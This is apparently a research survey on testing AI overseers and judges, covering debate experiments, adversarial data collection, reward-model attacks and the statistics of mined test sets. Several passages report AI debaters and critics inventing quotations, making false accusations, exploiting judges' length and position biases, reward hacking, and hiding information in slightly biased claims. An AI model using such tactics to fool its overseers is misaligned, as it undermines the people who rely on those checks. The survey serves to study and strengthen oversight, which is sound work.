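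Their main example is a debater who claims that two thirds of the papers on a topic support some conclusion. The judge will accept the conclusion if a majority of the papers support it. If the conclusion is false, at most half of them do, so the debater must be wrong about at least a sixth of all the papers. An opponent who picks one of the supposedly supportive papers at random therefore has at least a 1 in 4 chance (1/6 divided by 2/3) of picking a false claim, without knowing in advance where the false claims are.

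If the debater instead claims that exactly 50 of 99 papers are supportive, one false claim could decide the result, and the opponent might have to check all 50. Under the rules Li and colleagues propose, a debater who relies on such a fragile argument loses immediately. They measure fragility with a number ρ, which is 4 in the first example.

When claims rest on further claims, d levels deep, each debate catches a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ^d. With ρ = 4 and three levels, this is 1 in 64, so about 190 debates would catch a false answer with 95% probability. If each claim rested on 99 others, the bottom level alone would have nearly a million claims to check. The researchers also prove that no other protocol can do substantially better if it learns about the judge's views only by asking questions.

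The proof assumes that the judge is right about the small claim at the end, and that the honest debater can find a sturdy argument for the truth. Some true answers have no such argument. If a conclusion needs all 1,000 steps to be correct, as in many mathematical proofs, ρ is 1,000. The rules therefore exclude some honest arguments along with the obfuscated ones. An overseer that does well under these rules might still accept an obfuscated argument where nobody enforces them.

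### Debates about stories

In 2023 and 2024, researchers found that debate helped judges answer questions about stories they had not read. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), 19 people debated and judged, including 12 from New York University's debate team. The debaters could read a science-fiction story, while the judge saw only their arguments and short quotations that the software had verified. The wrong answer was the one earlier readers had most often marked as the most tempting, which gave the dishonest debater a better starting point than a randomly chosen wrong answer.

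Judges picked the right answer in 84% of 154 debates. In a comparison called consultancy, a single expert argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, and judges were right in 74% of cases. When GPT-4 argued instead of people, judges did about as well with debate (78%) as with consultancy (80%).

Michael and colleagues also examined why judges had picked the wrong side in about 25 debates. A mistake could have more than one cause. In 46% of the debates, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. The judge had overlooked a clear argument in 38%, followed a false intuition in 29%, and ended the debate after a single round in 25%. In 13%, the question was faulty. The debaters' ratings of the questions suggested that a perfect judge would agree with the official label only about 92.5% of the time.

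These causes matter when someone reuses the transcripts as a test set, because another judge may have no way to reach the right verdict if the honest debater never produced the deciding passage. Before counting a wrong verdict as the overseer's error, a tester should check that the transcript contains enough evidence for the right answer.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) found that judges chose the right answer more often when AI debaters were more persuasive. For each turn, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 arguments and a second model picked the one most likely to convince a judge. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy. Model judges were right 76% and 54% of the time, respectively.

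As the debaters became more persuasive, they improved more at defending right answers than wrong ones, so the judges became more accurate. More persuasive consultants, however, made judges less accurate, because nobody was there to challenge a convincing false answer. Testers looking for a judge's errors may therefore learn little from strengthening both debaters equally, and could do better by strengthening only the dishonest one.

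The most common cause of human judges' errors was again a weak case for the right answer, usually because the debater had chosen poor quotations. The model judges also had biases that an attacker could exploit. They favoured longer arguments and answers in certain positions, were overconfident, and sometimes believed unverified quotations despite instructions not to. Khan and colleagues limited the length of the arguments and showed each debate to the model judges twice, swapping the order of the debaters.

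### Debaters trained to win

Reinforcement learning can search for winning arguments much more thoroughly than picking the best of 16 arguments can. By 2026, researchers had used it to train debaters against fixed judges, but they disagreed about whether this made the judges more reliable.

Kenton and colleagues added a critic to their training, which raised the solver's peak accuracy on new mathematics problems from 72.6% to 74.7%. Peak accuracy reached 77.3% when they trained the solver on the true answers instead of the judge's verdicts, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap.

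The critic received more reward whenever the judge rejected a solution, even a correct one, so training encouraged it to search for false rejections. In early experiments without word limits, its critiques grew longer and it soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long texts. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this, but left the critic less room to explain subtle errors. The researchers think debaters will learn to exploit the judge during training unless something restricts them.

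They also tested a weaker version of the judge, which could not reason before answering and had to reply in fewer than 50 words. Against this judge, the critic routinely invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question, and these tactics easily swayed the judge. Letting the solver reply made the judge's verdicts more accurate, although the solver began to write in capital letters and make accusations too.

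Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment but got a less encouraging result. According to Kenton and colleagues, the solver became more accurate, but the critic increasingly exploited the judge with spurious criticisms. They suggest that the problems were too easy for the solver, which led Wells and colleagues to handicap it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens (words or parts of words). However, the critic's behaviour resembles what Kenton and colleagues saw before they introduced word limits. The two groups seem to agree that critics learn to exploit judges, and to disagree mainly about how easily researchers can prevent it.

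Kenton and colleagues also differ from Gould and colleagues (2026) on whether the critic needs training. Gould and colleagues used best-of-N sampling as a substitute for training, and found that a critic improved accuracy but that optimising it added little. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary experiments, critics that did not train alongside the solver gave no benefit. Sampling is a weaker search than training, so it may miss both useful and harmful behaviours that a critic can learn.

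Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal did not train the debaters in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026). On programming problems and abstract puzzles, debate raised the judge's macro-F1 score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of five pairings and gave no benefit in the other two. Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them.

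The second condition may be harder to meet. Kenton and colleagues' critic learned to classify solutions accurately when trained on true labels, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the true verdict. A judge that ignores good criticism but accepts unfounded criticism will both accept wrong solutions and reject correct ones. A test set made up of the solver's dishonest wins would miss the false rejections.

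### People, models and juries as judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested judges who already held an opinion. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false general belief about the topic. Each person chose between a true and a false statement, read one debate and chose again.

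Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy did not improve it. The study had 507 participants across five experiments, but this result comes from only part of that group. The percentages match 38 and 53 correct answers out of 92, so the estimate is probably quite imprecise.

Among the model judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall could be due to chance. The models started out much more accurate than the people, so a good debate could raise their accuracy less and a misleading one could lower it more.

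After the debate, about 42% of the human judges still chose the false statement, but many of them had probably believed it beforehand. To find arguments that mislead people, a tester would have to identify the judges who switched from the right answer to the wrong one. Without a record of the judges' first answers, a test set would mix successful attacks with errors that the debate failed to correct.

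Carro and colleagues also tested juries. Voudouris and colleagues (2026) had shown that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and had argued on theoretical grounds that a diverse jury might reduce this risk. The results for people support this argument, as weighting human judges' votes raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. No type of model jury significantly improved accuracy, even with more jurors. When similar models discussed a case, a lone correct juror gave in more often than a lone incorrect one, while the reverse happened in diverse juries.

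Juries of models may fail because their members make the same mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured this on ordinary comparisons between two responses, without any debate. In juries of a single Qwen3 model, jurors' errors had a correlation of 0.94 to 0.97. Under the correction Kaur applied to families of test items, seven such votes carry barely more information than one. With MiniMax models the correlation was about 0.7, which makes seven votes equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. Mixing model families under a shared prompt did not make the errors independent either.

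### When no dishonest debater wins

Even if the dishonest side never wins in a large set of debates, the result applies only to the debaters who took part and doesn't show that the judge is reliable in general. Sixty debates without a dishonest win put a 95% upper bound of about 5% on how often those debaters would fool the judge on similar questions, but a better debater could succeed much more often.

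In the consultancies that Michael and colleagues ran, GPT-4 fooled the human judges 13% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer, compared with 40% for people. A tester who used only GPT-4 would have greatly underestimated how easily a lone expert could mislead these judges.

GPT-4 may have done badly partly because its training had made it helpful and honest. Khan and colleagues likewise found that their models often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer. The team reduced the problem by rewriting the instructions and using wrong answers that the story made fairly plausible. A tester should at least check that a dishonest debater was trying to win before counting its defeats as evidence about the judge.

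Even skilled debaters who try hard may overlook a winning strategy. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their dishonest debaters may have done so or given up too early. A missed strategy is hard to detect from the transcripts, because someone would have to invent it and then guess whether the judge would have believed it. OpenAI's team, for example, recognised the obfuscated argument as a strategy only after months of attacking their own rules.

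Testers can look for such strategies more directly by targeting the judge's known weaknesses. In some of the debates in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), one debater used an argument designed to exploit a bias in human reasoning. Judges sided with that debater in 121 of 196 such trials (62%). They tended to be more accurate when they relied on physical evidence, although the sample was small.

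It also helps to check whether the debaters are still improving. Kenton and colleagues had solvers and critics from different points in training debate one another. Until about 40% through training, later solvers did better against the same critic, and critics also improved early on. After that, neither improved consistently. A dishonest debater's loss is better evidence after its win rate has levelled off than early in training. But the debater may have settled on one family of arguments, and the word limit that kept the game balanced also ruled out attacks that had worked before.

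Whether a false answer convinces the judge also depends on the honest debater's skill. A dishonest debater may lose because the opponent exposed a lie the judge would otherwise have believed. If the overseer will be used without an honest opponent, the tester should also show it the dishonest case alone, as in consultancy. In the study by Michael and colleagues, judges were right 84% of the time in debates between people, but only 60% of the time when a lone human expert argued for the wrong answer.

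A debate can also have effects that a correct verdict doesn't reveal. Holland and colleagues show mathematically that a debater can win with claims that are nearly accurate but slightly biased to convey information about an unrelated question. Small biases don't change the verdict, but the information they convey can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. A test set that records only who won would count every such debate as a success for the overseer.

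## Controlled comparisons of adversarial and ordinary collection

Most studies of mined sets, including Adversarial NLI, changed several things at once, so their results can't show what each change did. In 2021, three experiments isolated the effect of how researchers collect or select examples. They used language models that are now far out of date, such as BERT and RoBERTa, so the scores don't indicate how well today's overseers perform. But the comparisons show how searching for one model's errors changes a dataset, and researchers have since found some of the same effects in newer models.

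### The dispute over adversarial test sets

The experiments bear on a dispute from the same year. Bowman and Dahl (2021) argued in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* that collecting examples that current models get wrong is neither necessary nor sufficient for a useful test. They criticized both adversarial writing, as on Dynabench, and adversarial filtering, in which researchers discard the examples in an existing dataset that a chosen model gets right.

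A test built from a target model's errors can leave out important skills that the target already has. If a judge reliably catches arithmetic slips, a test built from its errors will contain few arithmetic slips, and a new judge that misses all of them could still score well.

The test can also favour models that differ from the target without being better. Suppose judge A errs on 10% of cases, and testers build the mined set from a random sample of its errors. Judge B errs on 20% of cases, but its errors are unrelated to A's, so it gets 80% of the mined set right. Judge C errs on only 5% of cases, but A gets all of those wrong too, so C scores 50%. B scores far higher than C on the mined set, although it makes four times as many mistakes overall. The set measures how often a judge avoids A's errors, so A itself scores zero.

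Bowman and Dahl preferred ordinary test sets with more examples and more reliable labels, but they estimated that writing 500,000 examples and having ten people label each would cost more than $1 million. Detecting an improvement from 98% to 98.1% accuracy takes about 100 times as many examples as detecting one from 80% to 81%. Needing so many examples is a serious drawback for testing overseers whose worst errors are rare.

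They did see a use for occasional adversarial contests, in which attackers search several systems for errors and the organisers compare how hard each system's errors were to find. In the example above, a contest would probably favour C, because attackers would take longest to find its errors.

Kiela and colleagues, who built Dynabench, argued that worst-case performance matters much more than average performance if people are going to rely on a system in critical settings. They accepted that adversarial examples can be unnatural, and wanted ordinary tests too. They also expected repeated rounds of collection to correct a narrow focus, since writers would exploit any weakness that a retrained model still had.

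The two sides therefore agreed that adversarial searches are useful alongside ordinary tests. They disagreed about whether researchers should use the resulting examples as a standard test for ranking models, and whether more rounds would make those examples broader. People from both sides helped test these claims. Kiela co-authored the two experiments on adversarial writing, and Bowman co-authored the one on filtering.

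### One round of question writing

In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned crowdworkers to three groups. Two groups tried to write questions that a model, BERT or ELECTRA, would answer wrongly, and earned a bonus for each success. The third group wrote questions with no model to fool. All the workers received the same basic pay and wrote five questions per passage, drawing on the same pool of passages, each the opening 100 words of a Wikipedia article.

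The researchers wanted to separate the effect of trying to fool a model from the effect of succeeding. For each passage, they put the adversarial questions that had fooled the target model in one training set. They drew the same number at random from all five of the passage's adversarial questions for a second set, and used the same number of ordinary questions for a third.

They trained several models on each set and tested them on questions from elsewhere. The table shows the results for RoBERTa, trained on either about 11,300 questions from the BERT group or the same number of ordinary ones. Scores are the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference answer.

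| Training questions | Test questions that had fooled RoBERTa | SQuAD (Wikipedia) | NewsQA (news) | DROP (numerical reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, successful only | 21.9 | 60.0 | 33.8 | 34.1 |
| Adversarial, random draw | 21.3 | 65.4 | 39.5 | 38.1 |
| Ordinary | 12.8 | 66.4 | 44.0 | 24.4 |

Training on adversarial questions helped models answer other adversarial questions, but training on ordinary questions usually worked better on other datasets. When Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT on each kind, the models trained on ordinary questions did significantly better on nine of 12 outside datasets, and by more than ten percentage points on six of those. RoBERTa, however, did better on DROP when trained on adversarial questions, probably because DROP was also collected adversarially and because workers trying to fool BERT wrote more questions about numbers.

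The random assignment provides direct evidence for Bowman and Dahl's claim about missing skills. In samples of 1,130 questions each, 148 ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 103 adversarial questions and 50 questions that had fooled BERT. BERT was probably good at finding dates, so workers learned to avoid asking about them. A test set made up only of questions that fooled BERT would have about a third as many "when" questions as an ordinary set of the same size, and could miss a new model's weakness with dates.

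Models trained on successful attacks also did worse than models trained on a random sample of all attempts, on most of the outside datasets and often on adversarial ones. Kaushik and colleagues conclude that trying to fool a model may matter more than succeeding. Wrong labels may partly explain the weaker results, since checkers reviewed only about a fifth of the questions.

For test sets, however, whether a question fooled the model matters a great deal. A RoBERTa model trained on older data correctly answered 32.7% of the ordinary questions and 28.6% of a random sample of the adversarial ones, but only 7.3% of those that had fooled BERT. Most of the extra difficulty therefore came from keeping only the questions that fooled the model. Testers who also save an attacker's failed attempts can measure this effect for their own overseers.

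### Twenty rounds on ten paragraphs

The question-answering study ran only one round, so it couldn't test one of the main arguments for dynamic collection, which is that later rounds fill the gaps left by earlier ones. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) tested this by running 20 rounds. To make that affordable, the study used only ten paragraphs, taken from old books on subjects such as sound, yellow fever and the life of Michael Faraday. Workers wrote claims for natural language inference, each labeled as entailed by the paragraph or not.

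Each round produced 550 claims under each of three conditions. Some workers wrote claims with no model to fool, some tried to fool a fixed RoBERTa model, and some tried to fool a copy that the researchers retrained after every round. No worker took part in more than one condition. Three other people then labelled each claim, and the researchers kept it if all three agreed. If they didn't, two more people labelled it, and the researchers kept it only if four of the five agreed.

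For the final test, eight researchers wrote 1,000 claims about the same paragraphs, without trying to fool a model. After the first four rounds, ordinary claims had produced the most accurate model, but adding more of them soon stopped helping much. By round 20, the model trained on claims from the updated condition was the most accurate, at 84.4%. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary claims, which implies that the latter was about 79% accurate. The model from the fixed condition scored between the two, and people scored 93.2%.

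Each claim from the updated condition cost about twice as much as an ordinary claim. Wallace and colleagues argue that the updated claims were still better value because the benefit of ordinary claims had levelled off. But a developer who can afford only a few rounds would do better with ordinary data, which is cheaper and more useful in the early rounds.

The fooling rate fell over the 20 rounds only when the researchers updated the model. Against the fixed model, it stayed roughly level apart from differences between workers. If writers had run out of ideas for the same ten paragraphs, they should have fooled both models less often. Developers of overseers could similarly keep some attackers working on the old version as a control, to tell whether a falling fooling rate reflects a better overseer or less effective attackers.

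The updated condition also produced more varied claims. In samples of equal size, they contained about 25,600 distinct word pairs, compared with 23,300 in the ordinary claims, and their sentences became more complex from round to round. The claims also contained fewer clues to the answer. A model that read the claims without the paragraphs was right 69.7% of the time, compared with 75.4% for ordinary claims.

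These results suggest that adversarial collection doesn't always make data narrower. There could still be gaps like the missing date questions, because a dataset can have a wide vocabulary and still omit a skill. Wallace and colleagues used all 20 rounds for training, so skills that the model had mastered by round 20 could still appear in the examples from round 1. A test set made only from the last round could omit those skills.

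### How far the two studies conflict

The studies agree that ordinary data is better at first, but they also differ in how much data they collected about each text. Kaushik and colleagues trained on about three questions per passage. In the 20-round study, workers had written about 220 claims per paragraph after round 4, when ordinary data was still better, and about 1,100 after round 20.

The second study therefore shows that adversarial data can help on a test that nobody designed to fool a model, provided there are enough rounds. The first study had left this in doubt. The second study was no more encouraging than the first about whether the benefit carries over to different material. Wallace and colleagues tested their final models on two datasets with other source texts, and all three conditions did about equally well, but no better than the starting model.

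The benefit carried over to a different model. ALBERT, trained on the same claims, scored 83.1% with the ordinary ones and 85.8% with those from the updated condition, which is 16% fewer errors. The gain was smaller than for RoBERTa, which suggests that some of the claims were specific to the model that workers had tried to fool.

Because the study used only ten paragraphs, it is a better guide to overseers with narrow jobs than to general ones. A judge that checks one company's refund decisions may get similar cases thousands of times, so repeated attacks could plausibly cover most of what it has to handle. A judge of arbitrary code or essays constantly gets new material. The researchers chose a few paragraphs to imitate on a small scale what years of collection might do, but nobody has shown that the pattern would hold across thousands of texts.

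### Filtering one test set with 18 different models

The two writing experiments compared training data. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied test data instead, asking how much a ranking depends on the choice of target model. They used adversarial filtering because it is practical to repeat with many targets.

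Their method, AFLite, uses a partly trained copy of the target to turn each example into a list of numbers. It then trains many simple classifiers on those numbers, using different random subsets of the training data. If enough of the classifiers label a test item correctly, AFLite removes the item as easy for the target. The process repeats until few easy items remain. In most cases, the first pass removed more than half the test set.

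Phang and colleagues filtered four datasets, two for natural language inference and two for common-sense reasoning, using 18 models as targets. They then tested fully trained versions of all 18 models on every filtered set. They found four effects that each matter to a tester comparing two overseers on one mined set.

**Filtering lowered scores and narrowed their range.** On MNLI, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with one of the strongest targets, none scored above 45%, where guessing would score about 33%. The 18 models were then within roughly ten points of each other, so a few items can change their order. If two overseers each get about 40% of a 1,000-item set right and their errors are independent, a gap of less than about four points could easily be due to chance.

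Scores can bunch together on ordinary tests of judges too. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compared 21 language-model judges on several benchmarks, using a measure of agreement that corrects for chance. On MT-Bench the scores ranged only from 0.376 to 0.511, so small differences had a large effect on rank, while on JudgeBench the same judges ranged from 0.271 to 0.875. A low average score on a mined set doesn't guarantee that the set separates overseers well, so a tester should check how widely their scores vary before using it to rank them.

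**Rankings depended on the target.** The order of the 18 models changed from one filtered set to another, most of all on the two inference datasets. Phang and colleagues suggest that the filtered sets may be unreliable for comparing models, or that they may just contain so many hard items that most models are close to guessing, which makes their order largely random.

More recent evidence supports the second explanation for most models. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (Li, 2026) compared 75 models on the exam benchmark MMLU-Pro before and after its makers removed questions that more than half of a panel of eight models answered correctly. The filtering changed the order of 261 of the 2,775 pairs of models, far more than the 16 to 39 expected from random subsets. But among models that scored clearly above guessing on the remaining questions, only seven of 595 pairs changed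 order, within the range expected by chance.

**Adversarial data hurt the target's own model family most.** When Phang and colleagues filtered a dataset with a model and then tested a fully trained version of that model, all but the weakest models used this way dropped several places in the ranking, and none rose. In a smaller check on rounds 2 and 3 of Adversarial NLI, most other models scored close to chance, while RoBERTa, the target, did clearly worse.

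Li explains why a panel member's vote can only lower its own score when the same answers are used for voting and scoring. Suppose eight models vote, and a question stays in the test set if fewer than four solve it. If exactly three of the other seven solve it, the question stays if the eighth model fails and is removed if it succeeds. Using stored results from a programming benchmark, Li estimated that this effect lowered a model's score by about 4.1 points on a panel of eight but only 0.4 on a panel of 96.

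Part of the penalty also applied to answers and models that were not used in the vote. When the researcher scored members of an eight-model panel on answers to differently worded prompts, they still lost about 1.2 points. If four of the eight came from one family, other models in that family lost about 0.7 points compared with a more mixed panel. These losses are small, but when a set is mined against a single model, there are no other votes to dilute the effect. It is therefore unfair to compare an overseer with a rival on cases mined against that overseer or another version of the same model. Testers could mine an equal number of cases against each and report the scores separately.

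**Disputed items became more common.** Five people had labelled each item in the two inference datasets. They nearly always agreed about the items that AFLite removed first. They agreed less about the items that survived filtering, and the stronger the target, the less they agreed. Phang and colleagues could not tell how many of the disputed items were ambiguous, how many were merely hard, and how many were mislabelled.

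Disputed cases can determine which overseer scores higher. Suppose 300 of 1,000 mined cases are disputed, and two overseers do equally well on the rest. If one matches the majority label on 60% of the disputed cases and the other on 40%, the first scores six points higher overall, even if the minority view is equally reasonable. Bowman and Dahl suggest either discarding ambiguous items or accepting more than one answer. Phang and colleagues suggest collecting more labels and scoring models on how well they predict the range of human answers. An overseer that has to approve or block an action can't give a range, so testers could report its scores on clear and disputed cases separately.

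These experiments support much of Bowman and Dahl's case against using one mined set to rank models, but filtering is harsher than adversarial writing. Writers can invent new kinds of cases, while filtering can only select from existing items, and these inference datasets already contained many easy items and some doubtful labels. Phang and colleagues found that Adversarial NLI and a similar question-answering dataset were harder for every model, but stronger models still tended to do better on them. They had too few such datasets to draw firm conclusions, and they recommend testing many models and never using the target model to measure how hard a set is.

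### Comparisons on reward models

*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* reports the nearest equivalent for current overseers. The researchers trained an attacker to write responses that one reward model scored highly and another scored poorly. They then added about 1,000 pairs to the reward model's usual training data, each with an ordinary response labeled better and an attack labeled worse. Accuracy on RewardBench, an ordinary test of reward models, rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%. But chat models trained on the resulting reward model's scores kept improving for two to three times as many steps before reward hacking began.

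An ordinary test therefore showed almost none of the benefit, which fits Kiela and colleagues' argument for testing the worst case. However, the comparison did not isolate the effect of how the data was collected, because the standard reward model received no extra pairs. A closer control was a method that creates extra pairs from responses to unrelated prompts. It also made training more stable, but less so than the attacks did. This comparison is imperfect too, because the two methods added different amounts of data.

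Chat models did best when the reward model had trained on about 1,000 attack pairs, and did worse when it had trained on more. The researchers suspect that the attacks were too similar. After two rounds of retraining, their attacker no longer succeeded, but other kinds of attack might still work. The 20-round study had the advantage of more than 100 people looking for new ideas in each condition.

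The attacks also differed between reward models. One model gave high scores to responses that repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and a third to text without punctuation. The last two were both from Nvidia's Nemotron family, and human judges confirmed that about 80% of the attacks on each had succeeded. But attacks on one did not work on the other, so a tester who reused them would have wrongly concluded that the other model was robust.

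## Mathematical results on mined sets and repeated rounds

To relate a score on a mined set to the error rate in use, a tester can divide real cases into those that resemble the mined ones and all the others. Let p be the share that resemble them, e_m the overseer's error rate on that share, and e_0 its error rate on the rest. The error rate in use is then

R = p × e_m + (1 − p) × e_0

Suppose e_m is 0.9. If one real case in 10,000 resembles the mined ones, those cases add 0.0001 × 0.9 = 0.00009 to R, or about one error in 11,000 verdicts. If an AI optimised for approval finds the same weakness and raises p to 0.2, these cases add 0.18 to R. The overseer and its score on the mined set are the same in both situations.

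A tester can therefore learn about e_m from a mined set, but not about p or e_0. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports results for a set of conversations built around cases that the company's existing models handled badly, and warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". OpenAI separately tests the model on representative prompts.

A tester who doesn't know p can still calculate its largest safe value. If the mined weakness may cause no more than one error in 1,000 verdicts, p can be at most 0.001/0.9, or about 0.0011.

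### Why e_m comes out too high and p is unknown

The target's score on the set can't be used to estimate e_m, because the set contains only cases the target got wrong. Suppose an attacker tries 1,000 cases on an overseer whose verdicts vary from run to run. The overseer errs 90% of the time on 100 of these cases and 5% of the time on the other 900. In a single run it will err on about 90 of the first group and 45 of the second, and the tester saves those 135 cases.

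The recorded error rate on the saved cases is 100%. If the tester reruns the overseer on them, it will err on about 83, or 62%, because most of the 45 were bad luck. The error rate over all 1,000 attempts is 13.5%. The formula should use 62% if real cases resemble only the attacker's successful attempts, and 13.5% if they resemble the attacker's attempts in general. A tester who saved only the successes and never reran them can't calculate either figure.

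Measuring p requires a rule for what counts as resembling a mined case and a sample of real traffic to apply it to. Before release there may be no such traffic, and after release p can change in response to the overseer itself. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) reviews a theory of this kind of feedback. Ordinary machine learning theory treats the distribution of data as fixed. In this theory, the distribution depends on the model in use and is written D(θ), where θ stands for the model's settings. Changing θ changes both the model's verdicts and the cases it will receive, so an update that lowers the error rate on last month's cases could raise it on next month's.

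Developers usually respond by retraining on the latest data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner show that this settles on a stable model if each update causes a small enough change in the data and the training objective is bowl-shaped. A stable model is the best one for the data its own use produces, but a different model, if used instead, might have a lower error rate on the data that resulted. Neither condition for reaching a stable model is likely to hold for an overseer built from a language model, especially when another AI is training against it.

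### Recovering the error rate by reweighting

A tester can recover R from a deliberately skewed sample only if every real case had a nonzero chance of entering the sample and the tester knows what each chance was.

Suppose an overseer has given 10,000 verdicts, of which 100 look suspicious. The tester checks a random half of the suspicious verdicts and a random 1% of the other 9,900, and finds 20 errors among the 50 and one among the 99. The unweighted error rate in this sample is 21 out of 149, or 14%. But each suspicious verdict had a 1 in 2 chance of selection, so it counts as two verdicts, while each ordinary one counts as 100. The weighted total is 20 × 2 + 1 × 100 = 140 errors, or 1.4% of all verdicts.

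Most of that 1.4% comes from one case. If the tester had happened to miss it, the estimate would have been 0.4%. *On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) explains that weighting by the inverse of the selection probability removes the bias but adds variance.

*Active Testing* (2021) applied this idea to choosing which cases people should label, with a correction that still works when each choice depends on earlier labels. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) reduced the computation enough to make the method practical for large models. A second, often smaller model predicts the right answers, and the tester is more likely to pick cases where these predictions differ from the target model's. On text classification tasks, including hate speech, the estimated loss was typically 25% to 50% more accurate than an estimate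 from the same number of randomly chosen cases. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) has the same aim and also keeps the estimate unbiased for the whole pool of cases.

These methods work for cases that testers draw from a log, but not for cases that people invent. Nobody knows how likely a writer was to think of a particular sentence, and the log may contain nothing like it.

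If the attacker is a language model, however, a tester can calculate how likely it was to write a given text. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) altered a model's weights until it often produced a chosen rare output. They weighted each hit by the output's probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If an output has a probability of one in a million under the original model and one in 100 under the altered one, each appearance counts as 0.0001 of a hit.

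Plain sampling needs an average of 1/μ runs to produce an event of probability μ once. In the setting that Yang and colleagues could check most rigorously, the reweighted search was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling for events rarer than one in ten million. The largest model they used had only about 2.6 billion parameters. The method can fail if the altered model produces the event mostly in one way and rarely in others. The rare ways get enormous weights when they do appear, so most estimates are too low and an occasional one is far too high.

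Other researchers search differently. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes sampling from a model steered towards harmful answers and correcting in the same way. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model, but regularly move effort towards half-written outputs that look likely to end in the rare event. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) split the event into a series of more common steps. For example, five steps with a 1 in 10 chance each make up an event with a 1 in 100,000 chance. They also point out that some earlier methods estimate the chance as exactly zero when the search finds no failing input, which a tester could easily mistake for evidence of safety.

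These estimates apply to one model and one source of inputs. When developers train that model against the overseer, its probabilities change and the tester has to estimate them again.

### What a random audit adds

A random audit, in which people check a random sample of the overseer's verdicts in deployment, measures R directly, without selection probabilities. If the checkers also record which cases resemble the mined ones, the audit gives separate estimates of p and e_0. The 3/n bound still limits which error rates a small audit can rule out.

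Testers can get a more precise estimate from a small audit by combining it with a model's judgements. Stanford AIMS Lab describes prediction-powered inference, which takes the model's average over a large sample and adds the average difference between human and model judgements (human minus model) on a small one. Suppose a model classifies 3.0% of 100,000 real outputs as resembling the mined cases. On a random 2,000 of these outputs, the model flags 62 and people flag 50, all of them among the model's 62. The model's rate on the small sample is 0.6 percentage points too high, and subtracting this from 3.0% gives an estimate of 2.4% for p. The standard error is about 0.18 percentage points, compared with 0.35 for the human judgements alone.

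This works well when p is a few per cent. If p is 0.0001, a random sample of 2,000 outputs will probably contain no relevant cases, so the audit can't measure how many such cases the model misses.

Developers can also run an audit before release. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, OpenAI takes real conversations, has an unreleased model rewrite the next reply, and counts how often a given problem appears. After release, it repeats the count on real traffic to check the forecast. Testers could similarly replay logged outputs through a new overseer, but those outputs would come from AIs that had adapted to the old overseer. The replay would estimate p before any AI began to exploit the new one.

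### Attempts to a first failure

The mean number of tries, which Nie and colleagues reported for Adversarial NLI, is another measure that doesn't require p. It equals 1/q if an attacker's attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability q.

The number of attempts needed for a first success gives only a rough estimate of q, because luck has a large effect. With q = 0.01, the first success takes 100 attempts on average, but half of all attackers will succeed within 69. If one attacker first succeeds on the 100th attempt, the 95% confidence interval for q runs from about 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 27. After 25 successes, the estimate has a margin of error of about 40%.

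The cases also differ in difficulty, so estimating the average number of attempts from the average q gives too low a figure. If q is 0.1 for half the cases and 0.001 for the other half, the average q is about 0.05, which would mean about 20 attempts per success. The average over the cases is actually (10 + 1,000)/2 = 505 attempts.

The same problem affects forecasts of what persistent attackers will achieve. Two overseers can both have an average q of 0.01 even if one has a 1% chance of failing on every case, while the other always fails on 1% of cases and never on the rest. If an attacker tries each case 100 times, the first overseer will fail at least once on 63% of cases, while the second will still fail on only 1%. Testers therefore need to know how q varies across cases as well as its average.

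Comparisons are also misleading when attackers get different numbers of tries. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that the meaning of a success rate is clear only when testers state what counts as success, the attacker's goal and the conditions of the attack. They examined a published comparison in which one attack got 392 tries at each request and the other got one. A request with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries.

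Mistakes by the checker confirming the successes can also distort a comparison. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both fail half the time and the checker is 80% accurate on each. Their measured failure rates are 46% and 60% because the checker makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems.

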